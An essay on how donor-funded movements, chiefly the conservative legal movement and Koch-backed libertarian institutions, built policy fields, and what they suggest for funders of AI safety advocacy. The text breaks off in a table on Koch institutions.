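# Philanthropy-built policy movements as precedents for AI safety advocacy

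## Why AI safety funders look to earlier movements

AI safety advocacy is the effort to get governments to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as people losing control of AI systems or using them to cause a catastrophe. A few wealthy donors fund much of this advocacy and much of the research and training behind it. Since the Second World War, private donors have funded similar movements in law, economics, arms control and global health. Their record is the closest thing donors now have to evidence on whether private money can build a policy field over decades, and what political downsides that has.

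The largest AI safety funder by far, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff, so Coefficient's staff look for the grants (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*). Moskovitz and Tuna still supply most of the money, which goes to causes ranging from malaria to farm animals as well as AI. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). When it changed its name, it argued that philanthropy has a role in this field because AI companies collect the rewards of more capable systems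 at once, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### What field-building pays for

Field-building means paying for the people, institutions, training and networks that a policy area needs, rather than campaigning for one law. Fellowships and courses bring people into the field. University centres give them posts and academic standing, and think tanks turn research into proposals that officials can use. Litigation groups bring test cases, advocacy groups press legislators, and election spending helps sympathetic candidates win.

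Some of the funded projects started very small. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who thought software engineers needed a summer programme to prepare them for AI safety careers. The project later became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which had five fellows in its first cohort under that name and no permanent full-time staff. By the time of Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. Other grants went to established institutions. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown and two think tanks, RAND and the Center for New American Security.

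### What US law allows each kind of organisation to do

US tax law limits which of these tools a funder's money can pay for. Donors can deduct gifts to charities that fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. In return, a charity may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) traces the lobbying limit to 1934, when one senator objected to tax deductions for gifts that donors made for "selfish" reasons. Suspicion of donors who use tax-deductible gifts to influence policy is therefore older than any of the movements that AI safety funders now study.

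"Substantial" has no fixed meaning. Many charities can choose a numerical test instead, which lets them spend on lobbying up to 20% of their first $500,000 of yearly expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $1.5 million a year can therefore spend up to $225,000 on lobbying, and one that spends $17 million or more can spend up to $1 million. Under 2% of eligible charities chose this test, according to a 2012 article cited by Chung.

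The rules are tighter for a private foundation, which is a charity financed mainly by one person, family or company. It cannot choose the numerical test, and it owes an excise tax on whatever it spends on lobbying. The tax is so high that it generally amounts to a ban, according to *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations*, guidance from the IRS, the US tax agency. Lobbying includes urging senators to confirm a nominee, as well as trying to influence bills.

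Much policy work doesn't count as lobbying, however. The IRS exempts nonpartisan analysis, study and research. A charity may also discuss broad social issues if it doesn't address specific legislation, testify when a legislature formally asks it to, and deal with agencies and courts on matters other than legislation. So a foundation can fund fellowships, professorships, think-tank research and lawsuits, which make up most of the field-building list. Foundations may spend so heavily on these slow methods partly because the law closes off quicker ones.

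A donor who wants to push a particular bill needs a different kind of organisation. According to the IRS, social welfare organisations under section 501(c)(4) may lobby as their main activity. They may also do some election work, provided it stays secondary. They must give the IRS some information about their large donors, though not necessarily names, and the public generally never learns who those donors are. Super PACs, which emerged after court rulings in 2010, are political committees that exist to influence elections. They may raise and spend unlimited sums, but may not give money to candidates or parties or coordinate their spending with candidates. They must disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money can stay hidden, such as when the listed donor is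 another organisation.

### How the comparison entered the field

Open Philanthropy's interest in history predates its AI work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made studying past philanthropy part of the first agenda item for the unit that became Open Philanthropy. He wrote in *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (2012) that he had found very little of interest on the subject. The organisation then began paying historians to research it. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* lists their studies, including two by Paul Rubinson that bear on nuclear weapons and a review by David Austin Walsh of conservative giving to universities. Others cover marriage equality, drug safety law and the Affordable Care Act.

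One of the historians had doubts about the exercise. In HistPhil's *Philanthropy and Historical Research* (2015), he asked on what grounds anyone claims that a philanthropist had exceptional impact, and whether the historical record limits such claims. His concern is fair, because Open Philanthropy deliberately looked for cases that seemed at first glance to be strong successes. A donor can learn from such a collection how others succeeded, but not how many did the same things and failed.

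*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) made the link to AI explicit. Luke Muehlhauser, who still works on AI grants at Coefficient, wanted to know how young fields of research or advocacy grow, especially when philanthropists try to grow them. He gathered candidates from the organisation's earlier historical work, skimmed a large almanac of American philanthropy, asked colleagues for suggestions and added fields whose history he already knew. He chose cases mainly by how closely they seemed to resemble the field of research on risks from advanced AI, as Open Philanthropy saw that field in mid-2016, and by whether useful sources existed.

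He ended up writing about eight fields: bioethics, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. The comparison was already in circulation by then. Muehlhauser credits early discussions of a 2016 article by Vaughan, on what effective altruists could learn from the neoliberals, with bringing that case to his attention. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them worry about AI.)

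Muehlhauser acknowledged that he had worked quickly and had studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and he relied mainly on one book, Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, which he thought might be the most impressive of the more than 50 histories he had read or skimmed. He mostly left out citations for the seven fields other than bioethics to save time, and he warned that his impressions of those fields were even more likely to be mistaken than his impressions of bioethics.

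He drew two general conclusions. The first is that donors have already tried most of the obvious methods for building a field, and these often work. The methods include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and open calls for proposals for an academic field, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for an advocacy community.

Muehlhauser's typical example is geriatrics. In the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation narrowed its focus almost entirely to the medical care of old people. It paid for centres, doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, new curricula, and training for instructors. It also worked with its grantees to get questions on geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Muehlhauser had little doubt that the field would have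 grown much more slowly without the foundation, though some of the grants disappointed and he found it hard to judge how efficient the spending was.

The "often work" finding is loose and should carry only modest weight. Muehlhauser did not estimate a success rate, and could not have, because he picked cases largely for their resemblance to AI risk and their good documentation. His sample does include two fields that stayed small, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, so it is not limited to successes. Hardly anyone campaigns against better medical care for the old, so geriatrics also had an advantage that a movement to regulate an industry will lack.

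He also concludes that fields differ enormously in who pays (large philanthropists, many small donors, governments or companies) and in whether the philanthropists involved were active or passive in their funding strategy. They also differ in how much of their growth came from deliberate movement-building rather than outside events.

American environmentalism departed far from the geriatrics pattern. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who told Gallup that air and water pollution should get more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Foundations gave early money to nearly every environmental organisation that started in those years, but large donors seem to have helped only a negligible portion of the roughly 12,000 local events that made up the first Earth Day in 1970. The biggest organisations came to rely mainly on money from individuals and small donors.

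The environmental movement gained one of its greatest legal assets, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, almost by accident. Senator Henry Jackson conceived the act, and the main environmental groups appear to have had almost no part in writing or passing it. Its vague requirement that federal agencies prepare environmental impact statements nearly dropped out of the final bill. Activists later noticed that they could sue agencies over those statements, and the first judges to hear such cases read the requirement broadly. That outcome is hard to credit to any funder's plan. This is the less comfortable of Muehlhauser's findings for a donor, because a movement can succeed for reasons that have little to do with its strategy, and a sound strategy can presumably fail for similar reasons.

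Muehlhauser was looking for parallels to a small research field, but AI safety money now also pays for policy work, and Coefficient has recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Fields that resembled AI risk research in 2016 are not necessarily the best guides to a contest over legislation. Coefficient still uses the history. Its 2026 letter cites the donor Ed Scott, who helped start the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, as a precedent for funders who create the organisations they want to fund.

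### Four precedents and three tests

Four earlier efforts bear most directly on AI safety advocacy today. In the conservative legal movement, a small group of foundations funded scholars, students and litigators for decades to change American law. The libertarian institutions that Charles and David Koch financed are useful because one family paid for nearly the whole range of tools, from university programmes to election campaigns, and owned a large company that stood to benefit from lighter regulation. Foundation-funded nuclear arms control is the closest match in subject because it also concerned a technology that could cause a catastrophe, although governments rather than companies controlled it. The Gates Foundation's global health work adds an example of a private funder working abroad, alongside governments and international agencies, on public services such as vaccination.

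The first two belong to the political right and had determined opponents at home. Muehlhauser covered only the legal movement as a separate subject, and touched on the Kochs in his sources on neoliberalism. All four are large and famous, so they are better evidence of what donor money can achieve than of how likely it is to succeed.

For each earlier movement, a donor needs to know how effective the funding was, whether it was legitimate, and whether it provoked a backlash. Effectiveness is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funding. A movement's victories don't measure this, as the environmental case shows. Legitimacy concerns whether the people subject to an exercise of power have good reason to accept it, which is a separate question from whether it succeeded or was legal. Backlash is organised political reaction against a funder or its grantees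 that goes beyond disagreement with a particular policy.

In practice the three overlap. Open Philanthropy told prospective donors in 2025 that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in delivering services, for example, because who funds a group affects its position and influence. A right-of-centre group does better with funders known to be right-of-centre, and a group working on European policy does better with European funders. Open Philanthropy added that many of its top grantees wanted less than half of their funding to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures.

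## The conservative legal movement

The conservative legal movement is a network of lawyers, scholars, judges and donors who set out in the 1970s to move American law to the right. Its first law firms did poorly, largely because their funding tied them to business. The donors then changed their approach, and most of what later funders admire in the movement dates from that change.

The standard history is *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the political scientist Steven Teles. Hartmann, who interviewed Teles about conservative philanthropy, says he is not a conservative. The right-leaning Claremont Review of Books nonetheless praised him for taking conservative ideas seriously without advocating them.

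### Liberal lawyers and the Ford Foundation

Republican presidents tried for years to make the federal courts more conservative by appointing judges, with little success. Teles argues that this was because liberals dominated the institutions around the courts, including law schools, the American Bar Association and public interest law firms, which sue on behalf of causes.

In Muehlhauser's summary, this dominance took decades to build. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal created a huge demand for government lawyers in the 1930s. Many of them leaned left and went on to private firms, law faculties and civil rights organisations. In 1963 the Supreme Court ordered states to provide lawyers for defendants who could not afford one, which enlarged a field that tends to attract left-leaning lawyers.

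Private money had already helped build the liberal side of the legal system when conservative donors began funding their own. From the 1950s the Ford Foundation spent large sums on legal aid organisations and on programmes at leading law schools. It also funded clinics, in which law students work for real clients. The clinics brought activists into teaching and gave liberal law firms free labour. The timing was good because the number of full-time law professors grew by nearly 250% between 1962 and 1977, just as the students who would fill those posts were moving left.

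### The failure of the regional law firms

Conservatives first responded by copying the liberal firms. In 1973 a group of lawyers left Ronald Reagan's administration in California to found the Pacific Legal Foundation, which would defend the state against lawsuits from welfare rights groups and other liberal activists. In an account from the Atlantic Legal Foundation, Reagan aide Edwin Meese recalled that some of the liberal firms had federal funding, while nobody had the resources to represent taxpayers. According to Decker's *Political Investment, the Grassroots, and Policy Change*, the start-up money came from J. Simon Fluor, whose construction business built oil refineries and pipelines. The foundation's president then sought more from conservative foundations and Californian business leaders.

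Similar firms opened in Denver and other cities. *Citizen Scaife* (1981) counted a dozen conservative legal groups, all of which received money from Scaife, one of the right's main funders.

Teles thinks organising by region was a mistake. The firms developed regional expertise when they needed expertise in particular issues, and they were far from Washington when power had moved there from the states. They also grew close to local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles whenever government intervention favoured their own companies. Much of the firms' work was writing amicus briefs (written arguments from outsiders to a case), and they chose cases that interested their business patrons. They could slow liberal lawyers down but had little agenda of their own.

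Decker's history of the Pacific Legal Foundation complicates this verdict. Within a year of its founding, the group was suing government agencies as well as defending them. Its main target was the California Coastal Commission, which required some owners of seafront land to give the public access in exchange for building permits. After a decade of litigation, the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that these demands violated the Constitution. The Reagan administration also hired several lawyers from the foundation and its sister groups, and they pushed for stronger property rights from inside the government.

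None of this was in the original pitch to donors, and it had little public support. The foundation never managed to turn ordinary Californians against the commission, and in the 1990s a Republican governor signed a bill that increased the commission's power. Decker concludes that a donor-funded group can change policy even when it has little connection to its supposed grassroots allies.

### The Horowitz Report

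In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation on what was wrong with conservative legal work. Horowitz had once been a liberal Democrat and soon became a senior lawyer in Reagan's budget office. According to Muehlhauser's summary of Teles, he made six main recommendations:

1. Develop a moral case of its own, so that young lawyers could see that a person might be caring, intellectual and firmly opposed to the left.
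2. Organise by function and issue rather than by region.
3. Put most of the movement's organisations near Washington.
4. Depend less on businesses, which blurred the movement's principles and made it hard to claim the moral high ground.
5. Compete with liberals in universities, not in corporations.
6. Concentrate on the long intellectual contest rather than on quick gains or on activity that is easy to count, such as amicus briefs.

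Horowitz was unusually frank with the funder about its own grantees. He thought the regional firms had confirmed their opponents' claim that the firms were fronts for business. He believed conservatives should take cases that linked them with underdogs and the left with large, unresponsive institutions. He also wanted to recruit law students early and, according to The Lever, wrote in the report of capturing "youthful loyalties".

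Many liberals credit the movement's strategy to a 1971 memo by Lewis Powell, soon to be a Supreme Court justice, which urged business to fund a fight in the courts. *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement* (Daley 2024) argues that the Horowitz Report mattered more. Teles's history supports this, since the regional firms were close to what Powell had asked for and Horowitz's report explained why they hadn't worked. But some lesser-known reports reached similar conclusions, so the donors might have changed course without Horowitz's.

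Conservative foundations cut their support for the activities Horowitz had criticised. By the 1990s they had shifted the money to groups that worked more as he had recommended, particularly two law firms.

The Center for Individual Rights opened in 1989. It kept its distance from business, insisted on trying its own cases and asked judges to extend legal protections to new groups. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), it persuaded the Supreme Court that a public university could not exclude religious groups when distributing student funds.

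Clint Bolick and Chip Mellor, two disillusioned veterans of the regional firms, founded the Institute for Justice in 1991. Their early clients included black hairdressers and taxi drivers restricted by licensing rules. In 2005 the institute argued in *Kelo v. City of New London* that a city could not take people's homes for private development. Even the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, filed a brief on its side. The institute lost at the Supreme Court, but the ruling was so unpopular that the case helped it a lot.

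Teles found that none of the earlier regional firms came close to these two firms' record of important Supreme Court cases, despite receiving millions from donors. The comparison is an imperfect test of Horowitz's advice, because the courts had also become more conservative in the meantime. But the change of strategy probably explains part of the difference, since both kinds of firm had the same donors and several of the same lawyers.

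Sympathetic critics saw drawbacks in the new approach. City Journal, published by a free-market think tank, complained that the movement had adopted liberals' reliance on federal courts and the language of rights while leaving state legal systems to the left. A precedent changes little if nobody goes to court to enforce it, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *My Review of Steven Teles's The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* faults pro-market lawyers for bringing too few follow-up cases after their major victories.

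### Law and economics

One part of the movement, law and economics, had done well from the start. It uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. For instance, a judge might ask whether a precaution would have cost a company more than the accident it would have prevented, allowing for how likely the accident was. The approach took shape at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Friedrich Hayek, the free-market economist, arranged for the Volker Fund to help bring one of the approach's founders to the university.

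Law and economics spread quickly because it gave professors new research to do. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, told Steven Teles that he had won tenure by pointing out that in bankruptcy a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Whole areas of law had never been analyzed in economic terms, and a young scholar of any politics could build a reputation by being the first to do it.

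Henry Manne, a law professor, built institutions around the idea. He ran economics courses lasting several weeks for law professors, and in 1974 he founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami, which later moved to Emory and then to George Mason University. He also raised money for the Olin fellowships, which paid for economics students to take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools. His best-known programme was a course for sitting federal judges, which about 40% of the federal judiciary had attended by 1990. Attendees included Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who both later joined the Supreme Court.

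The John M. Olin Foundation learned about the field from Manne and was then its largest funder for decades. John Olin had inherited a gunpowder and chemical company. According to Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), he resented environmental regulation of his businesses and was upset by student protests at Cornell, where he had studied. He wanted to take the universities back from the left. When he died in 1982, the endowment was about $120 million, and the foundation planned to spend everything and close, which it did in 2005.

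The Olin Foundation began with the most prestigious law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had law and economics programmes, other schools felt pressure to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989, Olin-funded programmes or centres followed at Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto. Olin and other conservative foundations put at least $4.45 million into the field from 1985 to 1989, or a little over $9 million in 2017 dollars. This very small sum was enough to gain a foothold in so many leading law schools because the schools already wanted what the donors offered.

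Manne took another route, building an entire law school around law and economics at George Mason. Crooked Timber (2009), a group blog that held a seminar on Teles's book, describes the result as an explicitly libertarian institution. This approach gave the movement more control, but only in one school, while the foundation reached far more students through professors it did not control, who often did not share its politics. Teles called law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law of the previous thirty years, and the Claremont reviewer noted that it was also, ironically, the least reliably conservative part of the conservative legal movement.

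### What the judges' seminars changed

Economists have closely measured the effects of only one part of the movement, Manne's course for judges. The two-week course ran once or twice a year from 1976 to 1998. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026) found that judges who took it used more economic language afterwards, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences.

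In an October 2024 manuscript, Ash, Chen and Naidu matched attendance records to about 200,000 cases decided by federal appeals courts between 1970 and 2005, and to about a million criminal sentences from federal district courts between 1992 and 2003. Comparing judges who attended with judges who didn't would be misleading because the two groups already differed. The researchers therefore studied only judges who attended at some point, and compared them using differences in the year they went.

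Suppose two judges sit on the same court, and one took the course in 1978 and the other in 1984. If the first judge starts voting against regulators more often after 1978 and the second doesn't, the course is a plausible reason. In the basic model, the outcome of a case is the sum of a fixed term for the judge, a fixed term for that court in that year, and γ, the estimated effect of the course, which is included only after the judge has attended. The fixed terms remove lasting differences between judges and anything that affected a whole court at once. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges on the same court hear a similar mix.

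The design assumes that the year a judge attended had little to do with changes in the judge's views. Manne's admissions policy makes this more plausible, because he invited all federal judges and took them first come, first served. From 1977 into the late 1980s, more judges applied than he could take, so some had to wait for a later session.

The estimated effects are large:

| Outcome after attending | Estimated change |
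|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations in the short run |
| Appeals votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up about 16 to 17 percentage points |
| Chance that a convicted defendant goes to prison | Up about 6 percentage points |
| Same, for crimes other than drug crimes | Up about 8 percentage points |
| Same, for drug crimes | Up about 4 points, not statistically significant |
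| Length of sentence | Up about 20%, but sensitive to the method |

The weaker result for drug crimes fits what the judges heard in class. Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, always started with the case for legalising drugs. The course otherwise spent little time on criminal law, so the harsher sentences may have been a side effect that neither Manne nor his funders planned.

The finding on regulators is the most relevant to donors, but in three of the four main versions of the analysis, the judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they attended. This earlier shift disappears under several reasonable changes to the method while the main effect remains, but Ash and colleagues accept that some judges may have enrolled because they were already moving to the right. The result also depends on weighting each judge's year equally. Because every judge in the comparison eventually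 attended, the design can't measure long-run effects or show how judges who never attended would have reacted.

In the abstract of a 2022 working paper, Ash, Chen and Naidu also reported more conservative rulings in economic cases generally and laxer antitrust enforcement, but they left both findings out of the published article's abstract. The antitrust analysis covered only about 100 cases, and most of its estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

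The 2024 manuscript roughly estimates that the course could account for 10% of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. Multiplying a rise of 5 percentage points among attenders by the 40% of appeals judges who attended gives 2 points of the overall 20-point rise. But the 5-point figure comes from a hand-coded sample of about one case in twenty, and another estimate from that sample was as high as 30 points, so the true share could be well above or below 10%.

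The study also cannot separate the effect of the economics teaching from the effects of the contacts and opportunities that came with it. The center kept sending the judges material and invitations after the course. Republican-appointed judges who had attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, and they seem to have had better chances of promotion to a higher court. Some of the change in rulings may have come from new friends and ambitions. This distinction matters less to a donor who only wants to know whether the programme worked, but it matters a good deal to anyone who plans to copy the lectures without the network.

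### Who paid for the judges' course

Critics objected to the course from its early years because conservative foundations and large companies paid for it. Judges stayed at a beachside hotel at the center's expense and could bring their families. In January 1980 the *Washington Post* ran a story headlined "Big Corporations Bankroll Seminars For U.S. Judges".

Manne had expected such attacks. Ash and colleagues cite a former director of the programme, who said Manne chose the first-come, first-served rule partly so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting judges whom particular contributors had targeted. The organisers could also point to lecturers such as Paul Samuelson, who was not a conservative, and to grateful judges from both parties. Ginsburg wrote that the instruction was "far more intense than the Florida sun". Ash and colleagues also cite other economists who found that judges with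 this training were less likely to have their antitrust decisions appealed, which suggests that some became better at a difficult area of law.

The admissions rule is a good answer to the charge that Manne picked his judges, but not to the charge that he let companies pay for what judges learned. Manne told Teles that he had once written to eleven major corporations, relating his request "heavily to antitrust", and that each gave $10,000. George Priest, who taught on the course, recalled that the liberal economists had to cover topics such as supply and demand, where their politics made no difference. The lectures stayed within mainstream economics, and the judges were free to disagree. Still, companies that expected to appear before federal judges paid to educate them, and those judges later ruled more often in ways that business would like. A litigant opposing those companies would have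 had good reason to mind, even though no judge took a bribe and donors had no say in admissions.

### The Federalist Society

Conservative students who felt out of place in mostly liberal law schools started the Federalist Society in the early 1980s. It organises debates, talks, conferences and student chapters. The Olin Foundation gave early money for a national office. By 2019 the society had more than 200 law school chapters.

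Teles identifies four functions of the Federalist Society. It recruits law students and lawyers to the movement. It trains them through regular debate, which teaches them conservative legal ideas and makes them more confident in arguing for them. It also makes those ideas more respectable and less stigmatized within the profession. Finally, it creates a network of people who know and trust one another, which Teles thinks may be its most important function.

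This network helped conservatives in government learn who was reliable, and it helped presidents find sympathetic lawyers for agencies and courts. In the Reagan years, membership was a useful signal to officials who wanted to hire true believers. Teles stresses that the network was a by-product of the debates. Lawyers came mainly because the meetings were intellectually stimulating, and they got to know one another there. If the organisation had offered only contacts, it would have attracted careerists, and officials would have learned much less about a person's beliefs from their membership.

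The society also avoided taking positions. It did not litigate, endorse policies or back candidates for judgeships, because its founders expected such choices to split the members. Its libertarians and social conservatives disagreed about a great deal.

The Federalist Society benefited from its restraint in 2005, when George W. Bush nominated Harriet Miers to the Supreme Court largely because of her loyalty to him. Society members divided bitterly over the choice, and the society took no position. Many conservative lawyers objected that the movement had spent decades preparing better candidates. Miers withdrew, and Bush nominated Samuel Alito, whom those lawyers trusted.

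### Teles's lessons for other movements

Teles warns other movements against copying these organisations. The Federalist Society suited conservatives because conservative lawyers were isolated in liberal law schools and had too few places to meet. A group that already has the sympathy of most professors would gain little from a similar club. A donor should start by assessing the weaknesses of its own side and the strengths of its opponents, as Horowitz did.

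Teles draws some general lessons. One is to be honest about failure. Horowitz criticised almost everything that conservative donors had built in the law, and they listened. Another is that old organisations rarely lead a change. New groups did most of what worked, and the regional firms adapted much later, if at all. Teles told Hartmann that philanthropy often matters most when groups have had their first successes and need to hire and grow, and often matters less after that.

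Teles also thinks that donors did well by funding a range of efforts and learning from the results, without a grand plan or much formal measurement. They backed people they knew and trusted, and accepted vague goals that would take decades to reach. Teles is right that bad measures can be worse than none, since counting amicus briefs misled the early donors. But this lesson needs the most care, because the regional firms also had confident, well-connected backers. Trust in people seems to have worked here because someone outside the firms was willing to tell the funders that their earlier judgement had been poor.

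Conservatives changed their ideas as well as their marketing. They first argued for judicial restraint, then for interpreting the Constitution according to its framers' intent, and later according to the original meaning of its words. These shifts came from years of argument within the movement, which brought donors no immediate benefit. The Federalist Society has continued to question its assumptions. Hodges describes a later national convention on public and private power, held when conservatives disagreed about how much to trust large companies.

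Teles wrote in 2008 that conservatives had learned to compete with the liberal legal network but had not displaced it. The Claremont reviewer wondered what the effort had achieved and expected Barack Obama's appointments to reduce the influence of Federalist Society members on the bench. A donor judging the movement then, almost thirty years after the Horowitz Report, might well have called it a respectable partial success.

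### Leonard Leo and judicial selection

The movement's biggest gains came later, through the choice of judges. Morton Blackwell, a Republican youth organiser, had already advised the Federalist Society to prioritise getting the right people onto the bench. The author Peter Canellos told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the society had been both an intellectual and a political project. He pointed out that some of the criticism of the Supreme Court that conservatives drew on had come from serious scholars outside the movement.

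Leonard Leo, who rose through the society, did more than anyone else to connect the two. *We Don't Talk About Leonard* (Kroll, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) describes how he came to believe that a majority of conservative justices would not be enough to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected abortion. The movement also needed suitable cases, the right people to bring them and the right judges in the lower courts. Leo built a network of organisations to supply these, and he cultivated the justices, including by arranging private jet trips.

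Very large anonymous gifts helped pay for campaigns to confirm judges. Advocacy groups under section 501(c)(4) can spend heavily on these campaigns without publicly disclosing their donors. This work was very different from the public debates that had made the Federalist Society attractive, in which lawyers of different views argued and the society took no side. The society could still truthfully say that it endorsed nobody, but the distinction meant less and less to outsiders when one of its best-known figures was helping to choose justices.

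During his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump promised conservative judges "all picked by the Federalist Society", according to CBS News. Leo advised him on his Supreme Court choices during his first term, and the court soon had six conservative justices out of nine.

### The break with Trump

The alliance broke down in public in May 2025, after the US Court of International Trade ruled that Trump had exceeded his authority by imposing global tariffs. According to Axios' *Trump declares war on his own judicial legacy* (2025), Trump responded on social media that the Federalist Society had given him "bad advice" on judges, and called Leo a "sleazebag" who "probably hates America". The ABA Journal's *Trump blames the Federalist Society and Leonard Leo for tariffs ruling* reported that the outburst deepened an existing rift. Leo replied politely that he was grateful to Trump for transforming the courts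 and that the judiciary would be Trump's most important legacy.

The dispute was about law as well as loyalty. Trump had based his tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents emergency powers. Dorf on Law's *Resist Schadenfreude to Make Common Cause with the Federalist Society* (2025) traced his anger to the view, held by some people in the movement and some judges he had appointed, that the act did not allow such tariffs. As the title suggests, some of the society's usual opponents even offered to work with it after the break.

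In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against most of President Trump's tariffs. Only three justices were liberals, so at least three conservatives voted against him. Trump called the justices who ruled against him "fools" and "lapdogs", but he was much milder four days later at the State of the Union address, where some of them sat in front of him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Softens Criticism of Supreme Court Over Tariff Ruling* (2026). Above the Law (2026) reported that he attacked Leo again that month.

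The judges followed their reading of a statute even when the result displeased their own side, which was roughly what the movement had said it wanted from judges. Federal judges serve for life, so neither Trump nor Leo could do much about it afterwards. This independence is a strength of investing in people with secure posts and settled convictions, but a donor who funds them should also expect them to disappoint some allies, and perhaps the donor.

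The quarrel had limits. Law360's *The Year Donald Trump Won Big At The High Court* reports that the same conservative majority largely agreed with Trump about executive power that year and significantly expanded presidential authority. He lost an important case, but he would not have had this court without the movement's help.

The movement lost its place as the president's trusted adviser. In 2005 conservative lawyers made Bush give up a nominee. Twenty years later Trump insulted their most powerful organiser without obviously losing support among Republican voters. Teles and Robert Saldin had already suggested a reason in their book about conservatives who opposed Trump, which Hartmann quotes. Wealthy donors had given conservative intellectuals a living that did not depend on the conservative public, and in 2016 these intellectuals turned out to be more isolated than anyone had thought.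 The same independence had let lawyers work for decades on questions that few voters cared about, but it also left them with few voters they could use to threaten Trump when he no longer wanted their advice.

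## Koch-funded libertarian institutions

Charles and David Koch, the brothers who ran the oil and manufacturing conglomerate Koch Industries, spent decades building a broader movement than the conservative lawyers, who had few voters behind them when they fell out with Trump. The Kochs first paid for libertarian scholars and think tanks, and then for an organisation that could knock on doors in most American states. This gave them a great deal of influence over Republican legislators on economic questions, but never control of the party.

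### Hayek's long-term strategy

The Kochs took their basic approach from Friedrich Hayek. Twenty-six scholars and thinkers met in 1938 to discuss a book by the American writer Walter Lippmann and to look for a path between socialism and nineteenth-century laissez-faire. One of them coined the word "neoliberalism" for the project, and the term came to stand for free trade, deregulation, privatisation and limited government. The Second World War interrupted their work, and in 1947 Hayek founded the Mont Pelerin Society to resume it.

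Hayek advised his allies to work over decades rather than chase short-term political aims. He wanted them to cultivate sympathetic academics, along with the journalists, think-tank analysts and others who spread academic ideas. He also encouraged utopian thinking about what a free-market society could achieve. Many funders accepted this advice. The Volker Fund's support for law and economics at Chicago was an early example.

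The neoliberals had little influence on governments for the next 25 years. Then in the 1970s many countries suffered high inflation and high unemployment together, and many people blamed Keynesian policies. Neoliberals had a worked-out alternative and supporters in universities and government. By 1980, in Muehlhauser's simplified telling, neoliberalism was the dominant economic worldview in the United States and Britain. He thinks this account is roughly right but gives too little credit to luck and to big business. Hayek's supporters could prepare for a crisis, but they could not know when one would come or whether it would help them.

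### Fink's production line

The economist Richard Fink turned Hayek's advice into a plan for spending money. When he first asked Charles Koch for help with an academic programme, Koch gave him $150,000, according to Politico Magazine. Fink later became an executive vice president of Koch Industries and president of two of the family's foundations.

Fink explained his plan in a 1996 magazine article, which he later republished as *The Structure of Social Change* (Fink 2012). Universities, think tanks and activist groups were all asking the Koch foundations for money, and each claimed to be the real source of change. Fink thought the criticisms of all three had some merit. Academic research may produce nothing tangible for decades. Think tanks write more papers than anyone could read, and too often measure their success by the amount of press coverage they get. Activists get results but lose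 sight of the larger aim and may compromise too easily.

Fink's answer was to fund all three as parts of one process. He borrowed an example economists use to explain investment. Robinson Crusoe at first catches fish with his hands. If he saves enough food to live on while he makes a net, he can catch far more. A developed economy has many such steps between raw materials and the consumer, and Fink thought ideas also need several stages of processing before they can change policy.

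| Stage | What it produces | Main Koch-backed institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Theories and research | Institute for Humane Studies, university grants |
| Think tanks | Policy proposals | Cato Institute, Mercatus Center |
| Activist groups | Pressure on politicians | Citizens for a Sound Economy, later Americans for Prosperity |

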